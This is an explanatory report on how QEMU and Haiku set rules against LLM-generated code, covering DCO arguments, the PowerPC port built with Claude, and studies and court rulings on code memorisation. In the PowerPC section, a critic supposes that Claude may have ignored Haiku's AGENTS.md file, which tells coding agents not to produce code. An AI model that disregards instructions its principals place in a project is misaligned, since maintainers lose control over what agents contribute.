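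Most reactions to the second version were favourable, but Berrangé never asked for it to be merged. A year later Markus Armbruster, another maintainer, asked him why. Armbruster (2025) reported in *docs* that Berrangé feared his text went too far in interpreting the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO), the statement that contributors agree to by adding a "Signed-off-by" line. After they discussed it, Armbruster concluded that the text was basically fine. He softened it a little, sent a third version on 3 June 2025, and had reached a fifth by 16 June. When Stefan Hajnoczi asked for final comments, Alex Bennée answered that the series was well reviewed and should be merged. Hajnoczi merged it in late June.

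| Version | Can a contributor certify LLM output under clause (b) or (c)? | What the rule covers | Room for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Not currently possible for most of it | Code | None stated |
| May 2024 | Not currently possible with commonly available tools | Code | Revision as the law becomes clearer; exceptions case by case |
| June 2025 | Unclear how | Any content, including documentation | Revision as the tools mature and the law becomes clearer; exceptions case by case |

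The most important change, in the second column, is from calling compliance impossible to calling it unclear. The first is a legal claim that a court could prove wrong, while the second only describes the state of the law. Armbruster added that QEMU was "not willing or able" to accept the risk. The new wording may have met Berrangé's concern about over-reading the DCO, but contributors still had to keep LLM output out of their patches. The ban also grew wider, from code to content of every kind.

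Armbruster argued that QEMU should start with a strict rule because relaxing a policy is easier than tightening it. He didn't elaborate, but a project that allows generated code and then learns that some of it infringes copyright has to find and rewrite that code, whereas one that starts with a ban and later lifts it has lost some useful patches. The developers made a similar argument in the message that accompanies the adopted text. They expect the legal questions to be resolved eventually and some tools to become safe for free software, and conclude that it is "best to start strict and safe, then relax".

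A drawback of refusing all LLM output is that a project learns little about how its contributors would use it. This drew criticism within three months.

### The argument from the DCO

The adopted text, which Berrangé, in *docs*, signed off together with Armbruster and Hajnoczi, contains an argument in four steps:

1. To satisfy the DCO, contributors must fully understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit.
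2. The status of LLM output is ill-defined, and the law on it is unsettled. Training material often includes large volumes of work under restrictive terms, and even purely open-source material comes under many licences, some incompatible with QEMU's.
3. It is therefore unclear how anyone could comply with clause (b) or (c) of the DCO for such output.
4. QEMU will not carry the legal risk of non-compliance, so contributors must not use AI content generators for their patches.

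The first step requires more than the DCO does. Somebody who signs under clause (b) certifies that the earlier work has a suitable licence "to the best of my knowledge", which requires much less than full understanding. This may be where Berrangé thought he had gone too far, although Armbruster did not give details. Knowing of no problem with the code is still not enough to sign under clause (b), because the clause concerns a particular earlier work and its licence. Someone who doesn't know which works an LLM drew on, if any, has no knowledge of their licences on which to base the certification.

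Clause (c) covers passing on, unmodified, a patch that another person has certified. An LLM isn't a person and has certified nothing, so "unclear" understates the difficulty of applying this clause to its output.

However, the argument does not address clause (a), the one a contributor would naturally cite. That clause covers work that the contributor created "in whole or in part". Somebody who designs a feature, prompts an LLM for the code and then corrects it can fairly claim to have created part of the result. This leaves open why creating part of it isn't enough.

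In the second half of the DCO's clause (a), the contributor certifies the right to submit the work under the file's licence. That right has to cover the whole contribution. If forty of its lines match somebody else's proprietary program, having written the other hundred doesn't give the contributor any right to the forty. Clause (a), unlike clause (b), has no "best of my knowledge" qualifier. If the LLM copied nothing, the certificate may well be true, but the contributor has no way of finding out. Clause (a) therefore also depends on whether the LLM copied anything, and the policy would be stronger if it included this point. Bonzini later made the point directly in the May 2026 proposal to relax the ban, writing in *docs/devel* that the DCO is about the legal right to contribute code, not about creative expression.

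Human programmers can't be certain where their code comes from either, because they have read thousands of files and may reproduce a passage from memory without noticing. QEMU accepts their signatures anyway. How much the difference between a programmer's memory and a model's matters depends on how often models copy. QEMU's developers offered no figures on that and instead based the ban on the law being unsettled.

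QEMU could have let contributors judge their own LLM output and bear the consequences, since the DCO already makes them responsible for what they sign. Berrangé argued that a contributor's signature on LLM output isn't credible at present. A maintainer who adds a sign-off to a certificate that the project itself considers doubtful is no longer relying on it in good faith.

Contributors can't rely on their employers' assurances either. Some companies tell staff that a particular model is safe to use because its vendor has agreed to cover legal losses. In September 2025, Bonzini pointed out in *docs/code-provenance* that QEMU cannot check whether such a contract exists or whether it would protect QEMU. Berrangé added that the employees probably can't check either.

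### A text stricter than its argument

The DCO matters only for material that copyright can protect. On 25 June 2025 Tsirkin, who had been away during the final review, asked for a softer rule on this ground. If a developer adds an argument to a function and has an LLM update every call to it, Tsirkin argued, the only creative part is the developer's decision, and the rest has nothing to do with copyright.

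Berrangé agreed that a change too trivial for copyright complies with the DCO whether the contributor, a third party or an AI wrote it, but he refused to write this into the policy. He argued that the boundary between trivial and copyrightable changes is fuzzy and depends on context, and that a general permission for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) would give contributors a false sense of security. He also didn't want QEMU to seem to encourage AI-generated code.

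Tsirkin replied that the text did not make contributors question anything, since it flatly forbade AI content generators. Armbruster answered that this was true only for people who stopped reading before the last paragraph, which allowed requests for exceptions. Tsirkin had the stronger argument. A contributor who reads the policy literally will not use an LLM even to rename a variable, although the mailing list shows that the policy's main author would probably accept the change. The exception clause did not solve this problem, because it required proof about the tool's training, which has no bearing on whether renaming a variable is creative.

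### What contributors may and may not do

QEMU declines a contribution if its maintainers know or suspect that it includes AI-generated content. Tsirkin asked who would do the suspecting and whether the rule was draconian. Berrangé said he meant a reviewer who sees obvious signs of an LLM, such as hallucinations (invented facts or functions), in a patch whose author has declared nothing. The policy gives no procedure for cases where the author denies using an LLM.

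The policy lets contributors use AI to research algorithms and APIs, for static analysis (examining code for faults without running it) and for debugging, as long as they keep its output out of the patch. Hajnoczi had asked for a clearer boundary. Berrangé at first thought saying so was redundant, since these activities are not contributions, but he later accepted that it did no harm. He saw one difficult case, a debugging tool that also proposes a fix. The ban covers the fix if it is substantial enough for copyright to protect.

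Documentation caused more trouble. Philippe Mathieu-Daudé, who is not a native English speaker and often struggles to describe functions, wanted an LLM to improve his sentences. Berrangé, in *docs*, answered that QEMU distributes documentation under the same terms as code and has the same legal duties for both. He compared the LLM to a human reviewer, who gains no copyright in the text by suggesting a few small corrections but may gain it by rewriting whole sentences. Contributors may therefore use an LLM as an "auto-correct", but probably not as a book editor or ghost-writer.

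Berrangé also said that he would rather read imperfect English, because it directly expresses what the author understands, and that he would trust a text less if it had been heavily altered by an LLM. He treated this as a tangent to the legal question. A year earlier, he had written that a grammar checker openly advertised as AI was a bad choice for QEMU, but that nobody should blame a user whose checker contained undisclosed AI.

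### A device model of 150 lines

Suppose a contributor wants QEMU to imitate a temperature sensor found on server boards. The contributor gives the manufacturer's data sheet to an LLM, which drafts a device model, the code that responds to the guest system as the real chip would. The draft's 150 lines of C contain a list of registers, functions that read and write them, a conversion from degrees to the chip's number format, and a reset routine. The contributor corrects 30 lines, tests the device model with a Linux guest and finds that it works.

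QEMU's rule still excludes the patch, because QEMU declines anything that includes or derives from AI-generated content. OBS Studio's developers would instead ask whether an AI system wrote the patch "largely or entirely". Under QEMU's rule, rewriting 120 of the lines instead of 30 would not clearly help, because the result would still derive from the AI-generated draft.

The list of register addresses may be too trivial for copyright, but the rest of the patch involves choices about how to store the sensor's state, divide the work into functions and handle invalid values. Two programmers would write it differently, so this is the sort of code that the DCO is meant to cover.

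The contributor then has to choose a clause. Clause (c) doesn't apply because nobody certified the draft. Clause (b) would require the contributor to know what earlier work the draft is based on. The LLM may have adapted the code for a similar sensor already in QEMU, in which case the licence would be suitable. It may have reproduced the manufacturer's sample code, whose licence could restrict it to the manufacturer's own products, or it may have copied nothing. Clause (a) covers work the contributor created, but the contributor created only part of the patch and cannot vouch for the right to submit the rest.

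The contributor could copy a hundred lines of QEMU's existing sensor model by hand, keep the copyright notice and sign under clause (b). They could do this even if the code were the same as the LLM's, because they would know where it came from.

The LLM can still help in other ways. The contributor may ask it to explain the data sheet and, after writing the 150 lines unaided, ask it to look for errors. If it finds that the code fails to clear an alarm when the status register is read, the contributor may write the missing line. Pasting in the LLM's version of that line would break the policy as written, though Berrangé would presumably consider one obvious line too trivial to matter.

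The contributor could also have asked for an exception in the summer of 2025, but would have had to convince the maintainers that the copyright and licence status of the tool's output was clear in relation to its training. Users of commercial chatbots normally have no access to the training data, so the request would have failed.

### September 2025: exceptions become possible in principle

Bonzini, another maintainer at Red Hat, raised this problem on 22 September 2025, after developers had discussed refactoring with AI at KVM Forum, a conference for virtualisation developers. In *docs/code-provenance*, Bonzini argued that nobody knew how to demonstrate the "clarity" that the policy required, which made the exception process impossible to use and useless for learning what the policy should become. Maydell agreed that nobody could demonstrate it, but concluded that this was the whole reason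 for having the policy.

The developers soon agreed on how to grant exceptions. Bonzini had first written of deciding case by case, but Berrangé objected that debating the use of AI in each patch series would be an endless burden on reviewers. He wanted exceptions for general situations or specialised tools, to be discussed on the mailing list and then added to the document. Bonzini had also considered a trailer naming the maintainer who granted an exception, but Berrangé thought exceptions should be set out in the document rather than granted by a person. Neither wanted trailers such as "Generated-by", because they would advertise commercial products in QEMU's history.

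Bonzini split the agreed parts into three patches, which the project merged that month. The first moved the list of permitted uses to the top of the policy and changed the policy's subject from content generators to generated content. The second dropped the demand for proof and let contributors propose "a tool, model, usage scenario" and so on that would benefit QEMU while reducing the problems with DCO compliance. The third clarified that contributors who rely on an exception still take responsibility for the whole patch by signing it off.

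The second patch changed the standard substantially, requiring a credible argument from contributors where the June text had required a demonstration. In the commit message, Bonzini wrote that exceptions do not "solve the AI copyright problem". They adopt a position that a reasonable contributor could hold, and record that the project is comfortable with it. There were still no exceptions, however.

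During the same discussion, Bennée praised the LLVM compiler project's policy, which encourages contributors to review and understand generated code before submitting it, and suggested that QEMU might require this. He had noticed more submissions on GitHub from people who seemed to have run a code generator without understanding the changes. Berrangé wanted to keep this out of the AI policy. He pointed out that people had long sent QEMU careless reports based on ordinary static analysis tools, so contributors should have to understand their submissions whatever tool they used. QEMU's AI policy therefore remained about provenance.

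### The exception that QEMU did not adopt

Bonzini sent the disputed part separately on 25 September. In *docs/code-provenance*, Bonzini (2025) proposed allowing AI for changes with "limited creative content", meaning mechanical transformations that can reasonably be made in only one way. The resulting code would be substantially the same whether a developer used an LLM, an older tool or a text editor. Bonzini encouraged contributors to include their prompts and keep generated changes in separate commits. Maintainers were to seek a second opinion and avoid applying the exception to their own patches.

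This was Tsirkin's request from June with an added criterion. The criterion fits the argument from the DCO well, because if every way of making a change produces the same code, it hardly matters which one the contributor used. Bonzini also argued that such changes are easy to test and review, and that an LLM can save noticeable time on them.

QEMU already allows mechanical edits made with tools such as Coccinelle, which rewrites C code according to a pattern the user specifies. When Tsirkin raised refactoring in June, Kevin Wolf asked whether such predictable tools hadn't solved the problem long ago. Hajnoczi answered that describing a change to an LLM in plain language is easier than working out the patterns, and that LLMs can handle reorganisations the older tools can't. Tsirkin, who had recently wanted to turn a group of true-or-false fields into single bits, asked whether Wolf knew a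 tool that would do it without major difficulty.

As a compromise, Berrangé suggested that an LLM could write a Coccinelle script and run it over the code. Reviewers could then read the script and check that it fully described the change. This would carry much less risk than edits by an opaque agent, but he admitted that it would hinder many uses of LLMs.

He also had a legal reason not to define the boundary. He argued that if QEMU published its own view of which changes fall outside copyright, it would weaken its position in a dispute and take on risk from contributors. When contributors from companies ask such questions, QEMU refers them to their own legal departments. The argument is understandable for a project that wants no liability, but it leaves individual volunteers, who have no legal department, to interpret copyright law alone.

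Bonzini's own example showed how hard it is to tell which changes the proposed exception would cover. It was a change he had made by hand to Meson, a build tool, and an LLM had since produced nearly the same result in a little over two minutes. Berrangé objected that the change also added new properties and a new function, which he considered creative coding. Bonzini agreed that parts of it went beyond the exception, and said it would have been better to write the new parts by hand and have the AI finish the conversion. Less experienced contributors would surely misjudge what the exception covered too, since the person who proposed it had done so.

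Maydell objected to exceptions in general the next day, though he said he wasn't claiming a veto. The existing rule was simple: the legal risks were unclear, and the project wouldn't accept them. Any exception would force contributors, reviewers or the project to judge what was safe, and he preferred a plain "no" until the law became clearer.

In reply, Bonzini agreed in principle but doubted that a total ban worked. The policy relied on contributors' honesty, and nobody could tell whether an LLM, a specialised tool or a person had made a mechanical change. Under a total ban, people who used an LLM had good reason not to say so. If QEMU allowed some uses, more people might disclose them, and Bonzini expected fewer hidden violations, even of the kinds that would remain forbidden. In May 2024 Hajnoczi had called the policy unenforceable but supported it anyway, while Bonzini now saw this weakness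 as a reason to change it. Neither side had evidence of how contributors would behave.

Bonzini offered to drop the exception if that was the consensus, and QEMU did not adopt it. The list of exceptions in QEMU's *Code provenance* stayed empty, and Bonzini still called the policy a blanket ban when proposing to relax it in May 2026.

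## What does Haiku forbid, and how was the rule agreed?

Haiku's developers, like NetBSD's and QEMU's, worry about the origin of generated code, but their rule is only two sentences in the project's policies. They state that Haiku cannot accept contributions, such as code, documentation and translations, "under ambiguous or incompatible licenses", and add in brackets that this "includes most content produced with the use of LLMs". Gloor (2026), in *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?*, quotes the rule in a list of operating systems that refuse AI code, and rechecked the list on 30 November 2026.

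Haiku's rule excludes code with an incompatible or ambiguous licence, and LLM output is only one example. Its licence is usually ambiguous, since nobody can tell whether it contains somebody else's work. A driver copied from Linux is also excluded, because its licence is incompatible.

Haiku's rule on LLMs is wider than NetBSD's, which covers only code. Haiku's applies even when a volunteer has a chatbot translate the menus into Finnish, although it's hard to see how translating a phrase as short as "Save as" could infringe anyone's copyright. A chatbot's translation of the whole user guide would be a more serious case.

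The word "most" allows exceptions, but the developers don't say what they are or who grants them. A participant in *Native apps* argued that the guidelines don't exclude output from an LLM that provably doesn't have the copyright problem. QEMU's developers had concluded two months earlier that nobody knew how to prove this.

### A rule without an announcement

Haiku added the rule some time between May 2024 and November 2025. There is no known announcement or vote. The project makes its rules informally. In May 2024, its policies page compared the community's standards to an unwritten constitution, a collection of rules that could change as problems came up.

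In *On the closure of the "On LLM policy of HaikuPorts" thread*, a developer described how Haiku's developers usually settle disagreements. They first talk in private, to spare people the embarrassment of public criticism, and if they still disagree they may vote on the mailing list. The developer was writing about who gets permission to change the code, so the LLM rule may have come about differently. PulkoMandy, the Haiku developer who has explained the rule most often, speaks of consensus and doesn't mention a vote.

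People's descriptions of the rule became stricter over time. In November 2025 a developer wrote in *Native apps* that using an LLM was "not currently banned" but made it much harder to check who owned the code. In the spring of 2026 a participant in *[Heavily Moderated] What are your thoughts on allowing AI on the forum?* wrote that Haiku did not allow LLM-generated contributions and that the matter was settled. That summer a maintainer described the agreed direction in *The ongoing genAI debate, vol. 1* as "LLMs are not welcome".

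The first two statements are compatible, because a project can refuse most LLM output without forbidding anyone to use an LLM. The third goes beyond the written rule, which does not cover whether the tools are welcome. The rule's wording probably didn't change, since people were already describing it as a clause about copyright in November 2025.

### Why copyright is the only stated ground

PulkoMandy and some other developers wanted a stronger ban. In *What are the AI usage guidelines for core OS contributions?*, PulkoMandy lists their other reasons:

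- LLMs harm the climate.
- Bots that collect training data overload Haiku's servers, which costs money and takes up time that developers could spend on code.
- AI companies rely on badly paid people to label their training data.
- Programmers come to depend on closed-source tools and have to pay a subscription to write code.

The developers reached no consensus on any of these. According to PulkoMandy, some people argued successfully that these things were acceptable or did not matter. The developers settled on copyright because it was easier to agree on. They hardly debated quality, since they expected LLM code to fall short of Haiku's standards and already had rules for rejecting bad code.

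Raising the wider objections conflicted with another Haiku rule, which asks people to stay away from politics. In *New Category for "AI-Assisted" Software?*, a developer who held these objections strongly wrote that sending a political message about LLMs seemed important, even if a ban on one forum had no practical effect. Later in the thread, the same developer compared the situation to vegans and meat eaters sharing a table, where it is sensible to talk about something else. The developer explained that the project had left the larger question unresolved and had banned LLM-generated code for different reasons, partly "to not have to talk about this".

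Opponents found the environmental case inconsistent and ineffective. One pointed out that Haiku's software repository had contained a bitcoin-mining program since 2023. Another said the bots would keep coming whatever Haiku banned, and recommended technical protection for the servers. A participant in *On The Merits Of LLMs* wanted the project to concentrate on making a great operating system instead of trying to save the world. Someone replied that a single vote doesn't change an election either, but many votes do.

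That reply is reasonable, but it only persuades people who already think LLMs do harm. The copyright argument doesn't depend on that belief. A developer who enjoys using Claude every day can still accept that Haiku must not distribute someone else's code under an MIT notice.

Basing the rule on copyright also limits its scope, because copyright matters only when protected material ends up in the contribution. If the rule were based on energy use, a contributor would break it by asking a chatbot one question, even without using the answer. The developers who wanted a stronger ban therefore got a rule that doesn't cover much of what they object to.

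One participant in the debate thought the only good answer was to move Haiku to the GPL and share Linux's legal position. That would make copied GPL code less of a problem, but it would not help with copied proprietary code. It would also prevent companies from building closed products on new versions of Haiku.

### The PowerPC port

The limits of the rule came up when somebody used an LLM to port Haiku to PowerPC, the family of processors that Apple used in its Macs until 2006. Haiku's own developers had seen PowerPC as an obvious second platform, partly as a tribute to BeOS, but according to a participant in *Haiku PowerPC compatibility*, their port never got past the boot screen. It had no driver for the hardware that connects the processor to the disks, so the kernel started but could not find anything to load.

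A forum member called omgmonsters took up Haiku's PowerPC port with a lot of help from Claude, Anthropic's model. In *I have made some progress on the PowerPC port*, omgmonsters listed repairs to the kernel's memory management and a new disk driver. omgmonsters also said they did not know Haiku's position on AI-generated code. Someone replied that code and documentation had to be written fully by hand, and omgmonsters proposed releasing the port as a separate distribution.

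The port soon reached a working desktop, first in an emulator and then on real Macs. omgmonsters named it Tabby and published a disk image after testing it on only two machines. A later installer image came with a warning that it was extremely experimental. By then the port had run on machines from a late-1990s iMac to a 1.5 GHz PowerBook. One tester could start it on another PowerBook, but neither the trackpad nor a USB mouse worked.

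A critic replied that none of this could help Haiku, and quoted AGENTS.md, a file in Haiku's source code. Coding agents look for a file with this name when they start work on a project and treat it as instructions. Haiku's version begins its policies with "No AI-generated code" and requires a human to write every contribution. It also excludes any material "generated or modified with AI assistance". The critic concluded that either omgmonsters had got around the file or Claude had ignored it.

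AGENTS.md is stricter than the official policy, which excludes "most" LLM content, and only because of licensing. A participant in the guidelines thread pointed out that the official policies are on the website and that AGENTS.md is meant for agents, not people. The difference may be deliberate, since an agent can't judge whether its own output is free of licensing problems, and an unconditional instruction is therefore safer than a conditional one. But people read the file too, and the critic had mistaken it for the official policy.

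Neither text prevented omgmonsters from doing the work. Another participant explained that AGENTS.md is not a licence and has no legal force, so anyone may change Haiku with any tool and share the result, as long as they don't submit it to the project. The participant added that Haiku would no longer count as open source if it put such a restriction into its licence.

### Code, notes and bugs

Early in the thread, somebody suggested that Claude summarise its changes so that a person could reimplement them for Haiku without using the generated code. This started an argument about how indirect the use of an LLM has to be to be allowed.

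One participant thought basing a change directly on LLM-generated documentation was clearly AI assistance and therefore forbidden. Another saw a difference between having an LLM write the code and reading its notes before writing new code, and believed European law protects the second practice when the aim is to work with hardware you own. A third asked what would happen if an AI found a real bug and a human confirmed it. Under the strictest reading, nobody could ever fix it, and Haiku's developers would have to live in a "no AI village" to avoid contamination from articles and forum answers.

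PulkoMandy's answer follows from the rule's basis in copyright. The rule makes sense only for code that an LLM generated directly, so contributors may use an LLM to study a problem or build a prototype and then write the code themselves.

If Claude writes the missing disk driver and a contributor submits it, nobody can tell whether parts of it come from the Linux driver for the same chip, and the licence is ambiguous. If Claude instead writes notes that list the chip's registers and the order in which to set them, the contributor learns only facts about the hardware that copyright doesn't protect, as Haiku's programmers already do from GPL drivers. The notes are no longer safe if they contain code that the contributor copies. The contributor also couldn't submit the notes as documentation, because the policy covers documentation too.

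A participant in the PowerPC thread thought an engineer could go through Tabby's changes and produce a clean-room design for Haiku. In a strict clean-room procedure, one person studies the existing code and describes it, and a second person, who has never seen the code, works only from the description. An engineer who does both jobs has less protection. PulkoMandy would still accept this, and wrote in *Shhh... Haiku isn't blind anymore!* that reading generated code and writing something based on it would be fine.

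In the same post, PulkoMandy said that contributors could satisfy the policy by searching the web for snippets of the code to make sure that nobody had copied them from elsewhere. On that reading, Haiku would accept generated code after a check, which is hard to reconcile with the later statements that it does not allow LLM-generated contributions. A search would also be weak evidence that code is original. It can find a well-known function that an LLM has repeated word for word, but it can easily miss a copy with different variable names, and it cannot find proprietary code that was never on the public web.

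Using an LLM to find a bug is the easiest case. A few of the fixes needed for the PowerPC work concerned byte order. An x86 processor stores the number 1 in four bytes as 01 00 00 00, and a PowerPC processor that reads these bytes in its usual order gets 16,777,216. The fix is often one call to a byte-swapping function, and any programmer who knew about the bug would write nearly the same line. In *I have made some progress on the PowerPC port*, a participant guessed that Haiku could at least accept such one- or two-line fixes, and another encouraged people to submit them for review. This is close to the exception for changes with "limited creative content" that Bonzini had proposed for QEMU.

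It is still unsettled whether the rule covers autocompletion. In the spring of 2026, someone describing the open questions asked whether "smart" completion based on an LLM differed from having an LLM write the whole program. They thought it differed in software quality, but not in its use of resources or its dependence on closed technology. For copyright, the length of the completion probably matters most.

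omgmonsters decided to stay well inside all of these limits. They would not submit any code from the project, not even the parts they had written by hand, because they believed that work with AI input had strongly influenced those too. They also decided against publishing a detailed checklist from which others could write the changes again, since this seemed to go against the spirit of the policy. PulkoMandy's reading would have allowed both. Haiku thus lost a set of notes about hardware that its own developers had failed to support, because a contributor who respected the project took the rule to be stricter than it is.

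Even without the rule, the notes might not have led to a merged port. PulkoMandy warned that someone must be willing to review a contribution made with an LLM's help, and that some of Haiku's most active developers are not. Such a patch may wait a long time or forever, or the developers may reject it outright. So a patch that the rule permits can still fail for reasons on which the developers reached no consensus when they agreed on the rule.

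### Old hardware and new forks

The port was also the best example for the rule's critics. One of them argued that few people can program old machines at a low level, and that those people seldom want to keep the machines running. If LLMs can do this work, the critic argued, more old computers will stay in use and fewer will be thrown away, which might offset some of the environmental harm. In *Haikode*, the owner of a Sony VAIO P, a tiny netbook, reported that a patch made with Claude's help had let Haiku use all of its processor's cores instead of half. A software engineer in South Korea had used Claude Code to get Haiku running on an old PC, and reviewed the generated code before approving it. The engineer knew the policy and so never meant to submit the code, but wondered whether volunteer projects that reject AI entirely were missing something.

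An opponent answered that old systems with generated code would be a security nightmare, and that old machines do very little computing for the electricity they use. The opponent also thought the hobby lost its point if people no longer learned how the machines worked, when they could have asked on the forum and met somebody who knew.

Tabby's users browse the web on Macs that Haiku had never supported, so the claim that such ports have no practical use is too strong. But Tabby is not yet evidence that anyone can maintain the generated code for years, which Haiku's developers would have to do if they accepted it.

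Someone proposed a contest in which one team would write code by hand, another would use any AI tools it liked, and a jury would judge the code without knowing who wrote it. A maintainer expected the LLM team to win over a few days but was less sure it would win over several years. The contest would not have decided much about the rule, since good code can still have an unclear licence.

The debate then turned to software that Haiku's developers don't write. HaikuPorts is a collection of recipes, short files that tell Haiku how to build programs from other projects. In May 2026 its contributors debated a strict ban on their mailing list. According to a post in *On LLM policy of HaikuPorts*, the developer waddlesplash reported that almost all of them supported it or at least did not object. 3dEyes, who ports programs to Haiku, opposed any ban and even a label, arguing that users should decide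 what they install. Another contributor said they might have used an LLM to write some recipes, which they regarded as filling in forms. Moderators closed the forum thread and sent people to the mailing list, and several members complained in *On the closure of the "On LLM policy of HaikuPorts" thread* that a small group was silencing dissent. waddlesplash replied that people could still object to the project's policies, but that unproductive discussions had to end at some point.

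More moderate members wanted to keep the rule and explain it better. One suggested in *The ongoing genAI debate, vol. 1* that Haiku keep refusing generated changes but tell capable developers who use LLMs how they could still contribute, rather than let them think they were unwelcome. Such advice might have helped omgmonsters.

The maintainer who had written that LLMs were not welcome proposed a peaceful split. People who wanted to use LLMs could start a fork, a separate version of Haiku, and keep merging the work that Haiku's developers did by hand. If the fork became much more successful, Haiku, Inc. could give it the Haiku name. One such fork, RenkuOS, now exists and explicitly accepts AI-assisted code. It can use everything that Haiku publishes, but under the present rule Haiku cannot accept most of the code that RenkuOS contributors generate with AI.

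## How real is the copyright risk in code written by a language model?

NetBSD, QEMU and Haiku base their rules on copyright, and OBS Studio gives it as a second reason. Their talk of tainted code, unclear status and ambiguous licences can refer to three separate worries:

- An LLM may reproduce somebody's protected code.
- Training may make everything an LLM produces a derivative work of the code it learned from, even if the output resembles none of it.
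- Nobody may own the copyright in the output, in which case the project has nothing to license.

Researchers can measure how often LLMs copy. The other two worries are about the law, which courts have only partly settled.

### How a model comes to copy code

An LLM learns by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous amount of text. A function that appears once in that text usually has little effect on the model. If hundreds of projects have copied the same function, the model trains on it hundreds of times and may learn to produce all of it from the first line. Reproducing training data exactly or nearly so is called memorisation. According to *ParaPO* (2025), larger models memorise more, and models memorise repeated passages most readily. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that code models memorise licence texts, which are very common,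 but also documentation, data structures and even unique snippets, and that most of this memorisation is inexact.

In the best-known case, from 2021, GitHub Copilot reproduced a fast square-root routine from the game Quake III, including the original comments. The game's code is under the GPL, but Copilot added a different licence. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) describes how early Copilot copied code without a licence or with the wrong author and licence. GitHub estimated in 2021 that about 0.1% of Copilot's suggestions contained code copied verbatim from its training data.

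Training only on permissively licensed code would reduce the problem but not remove it. The BSD and MIT licences still require copies to keep the copyright notice, and developers cannot easily tell which code is permissive. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) cites a study by Katzy and colleagues, who found licence inconsistencies in every training dataset they examined, even though the people who built the datasets had selected repositories by licence.

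### How often models copy

There are only so many ways to write a short function, so a match with the training data may be a coincidence. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing a target model that trained on a file with a reference model that did not. The researchers give both models the opening of the file. If only the target model produces the continuation, it has memorised that code, but if both do, the code was predictable anyway. Copyright law makes a similar distinction, since two programmers who independently write the same twenty lines do not infringe each other's rights.

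Training a large model twice would cost too much, so Meeus and colleagues used an earlier version of each of four open models as the reference and a later version as the target. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines in five languages, including C, and kept those that another LLM judged to contain meaningful logic. They gave each model a function's signature (its name and parameters) and the code just before the function. They counted a result as nearly verbatim if it scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much two texts overlap in short runs of tokens. The target models had memorised between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions nearly verbatim.

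These figures may be too low for copyright purposes, because the reference models had often seen similar code earlier. The largest target model reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions nearly verbatim and its reference model reproduced 1.2%, but only 0.5% counted as memorised. Some of the rest was probably boilerplate that any model would produce, but some may have been copied from earlier training data, and the test does not count those copies.

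Meeus and colleagues also had a coding agent run the original and generated functions on the same inputs. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, only the target model generated code with different text but nearly the same behaviour. This should worry companies with secret algorithms more than open-source projects, because copyright doesn't cover what a program does, although a close copy of its structure can still infringe.

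In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to how contributors normally use a model than typing in the opening of somebody else's file. They selected 7,347 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from 146 popular repositories under copyleft licences. Each method had at least ten lines and a detailed descriptive comment. The researchers asked GPT-4 to write each method five times from its signature and comment, and compared the answers with the originals using JPlag, a plagiarism detector. After checking a selection of answers by hand, they treated a similarity above 0.7 as suspicious.

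Of the 6,917 methods with valid answers, 1.48% had an average similarity above 0.7 over the five attempts, and 3.35% exceeded 0.7 in at least one attempt. JPlag found no similarity for more than four fifths of the methods. But when the researchers added the rest of the original class to the prompt, the two figures rose to 9.73% and 19.50%. They also told GPT-4 not to copy any known implementation, and concluded that it showed no awareness of reproducing protected code.

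The effect of context depends on whose code it contains. An agent working in QEMU's repository reads QEMU's own files. If they lead it to reproduce more of QEMU's code, the project already has a licence for that code. A Haiku contributor who gives an LLM half of a Linux driver and asks for the other half is much closer to the situation Colombo and colleagues tested.

A high similarity score doesn't prove infringement. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a method that counts bribes in a queue. The method scored 1.0 and printed the same message as the original, "Too chaotic". But it solves a well-known exercise on the practice site HackerRank. The exercise requires that message, and many programmers have published nearly the same answer.

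Neither study tested the commercial agents that contributors use in late 2026. These agents may copy less, because their developers remove more duplicates from the training data, or more, because the models are larger. Meeus and colleagues mention, as a worrying sign, that OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bugs in open-source projects, after finding that leading models reproduced the projects' own fixes almost word for word.

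### What courts have decided about copying

A project that distributes copied code can infringe copyright without knowing it. Someone who wrote the code themselves may be able to show they never saw the original. Someone who used an LLM can hardly show that the model wasn't trained on the original, because the training data may include every public repository on GitHub.

The leading case about code is *Doe v. GitHub*, which programmers brought in 2022 against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. They said Copilot reproduced their code without its copyright notices, and gave examples that were "essentially verbatim". On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, rejected their claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing such notices from a work. Judge Miller (2026) reasoned that Copilot removes nothing from an existing copy, because it creates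 new works that never contained the notices.

The court ruled only on the DMCA claim. It did not decide whether training is lawful or whether a near-verbatim copy infringes copyright, and two claims for breach of contract remain in the complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had supported this outcome in court, welcomed the ruling as a win for programmers (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). CCIA, a trade association that had also filed a brief for the defendants' side, claimed in a headline that the court had saved AI training (*Doe v. Github*, 2026), but it concedes that the ruling is no blanket defence for AI-generated code.

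The ruling makes one kind of lawsuit against a volunteer project less likely. The owner of a copied function can no longer rely on the missing notice alone, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. The owner can still bring an ordinary infringement suit against anyone who distributes the function.

German judges have been stricter with AI companies. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided a case against OpenAI over nine song lyrics, brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court found two kinds of copying, one in ChatGPT's answers and one inside the model, which contained the lyrics in reproducible form. The court held OpenAI responsible for the answers because GEMA had used simple prompts, such as a request for a song's chorus. If a user deliberately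 provokes a copy, responsibility may pass to the user.

The same court ruled similarly against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. GEMA had repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the most similar results, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, an English court had found no memorisation in an image model, so the outcome may depend on the model. None of these decisions is final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists OpenAI's case as pending before the higher court in Munich.

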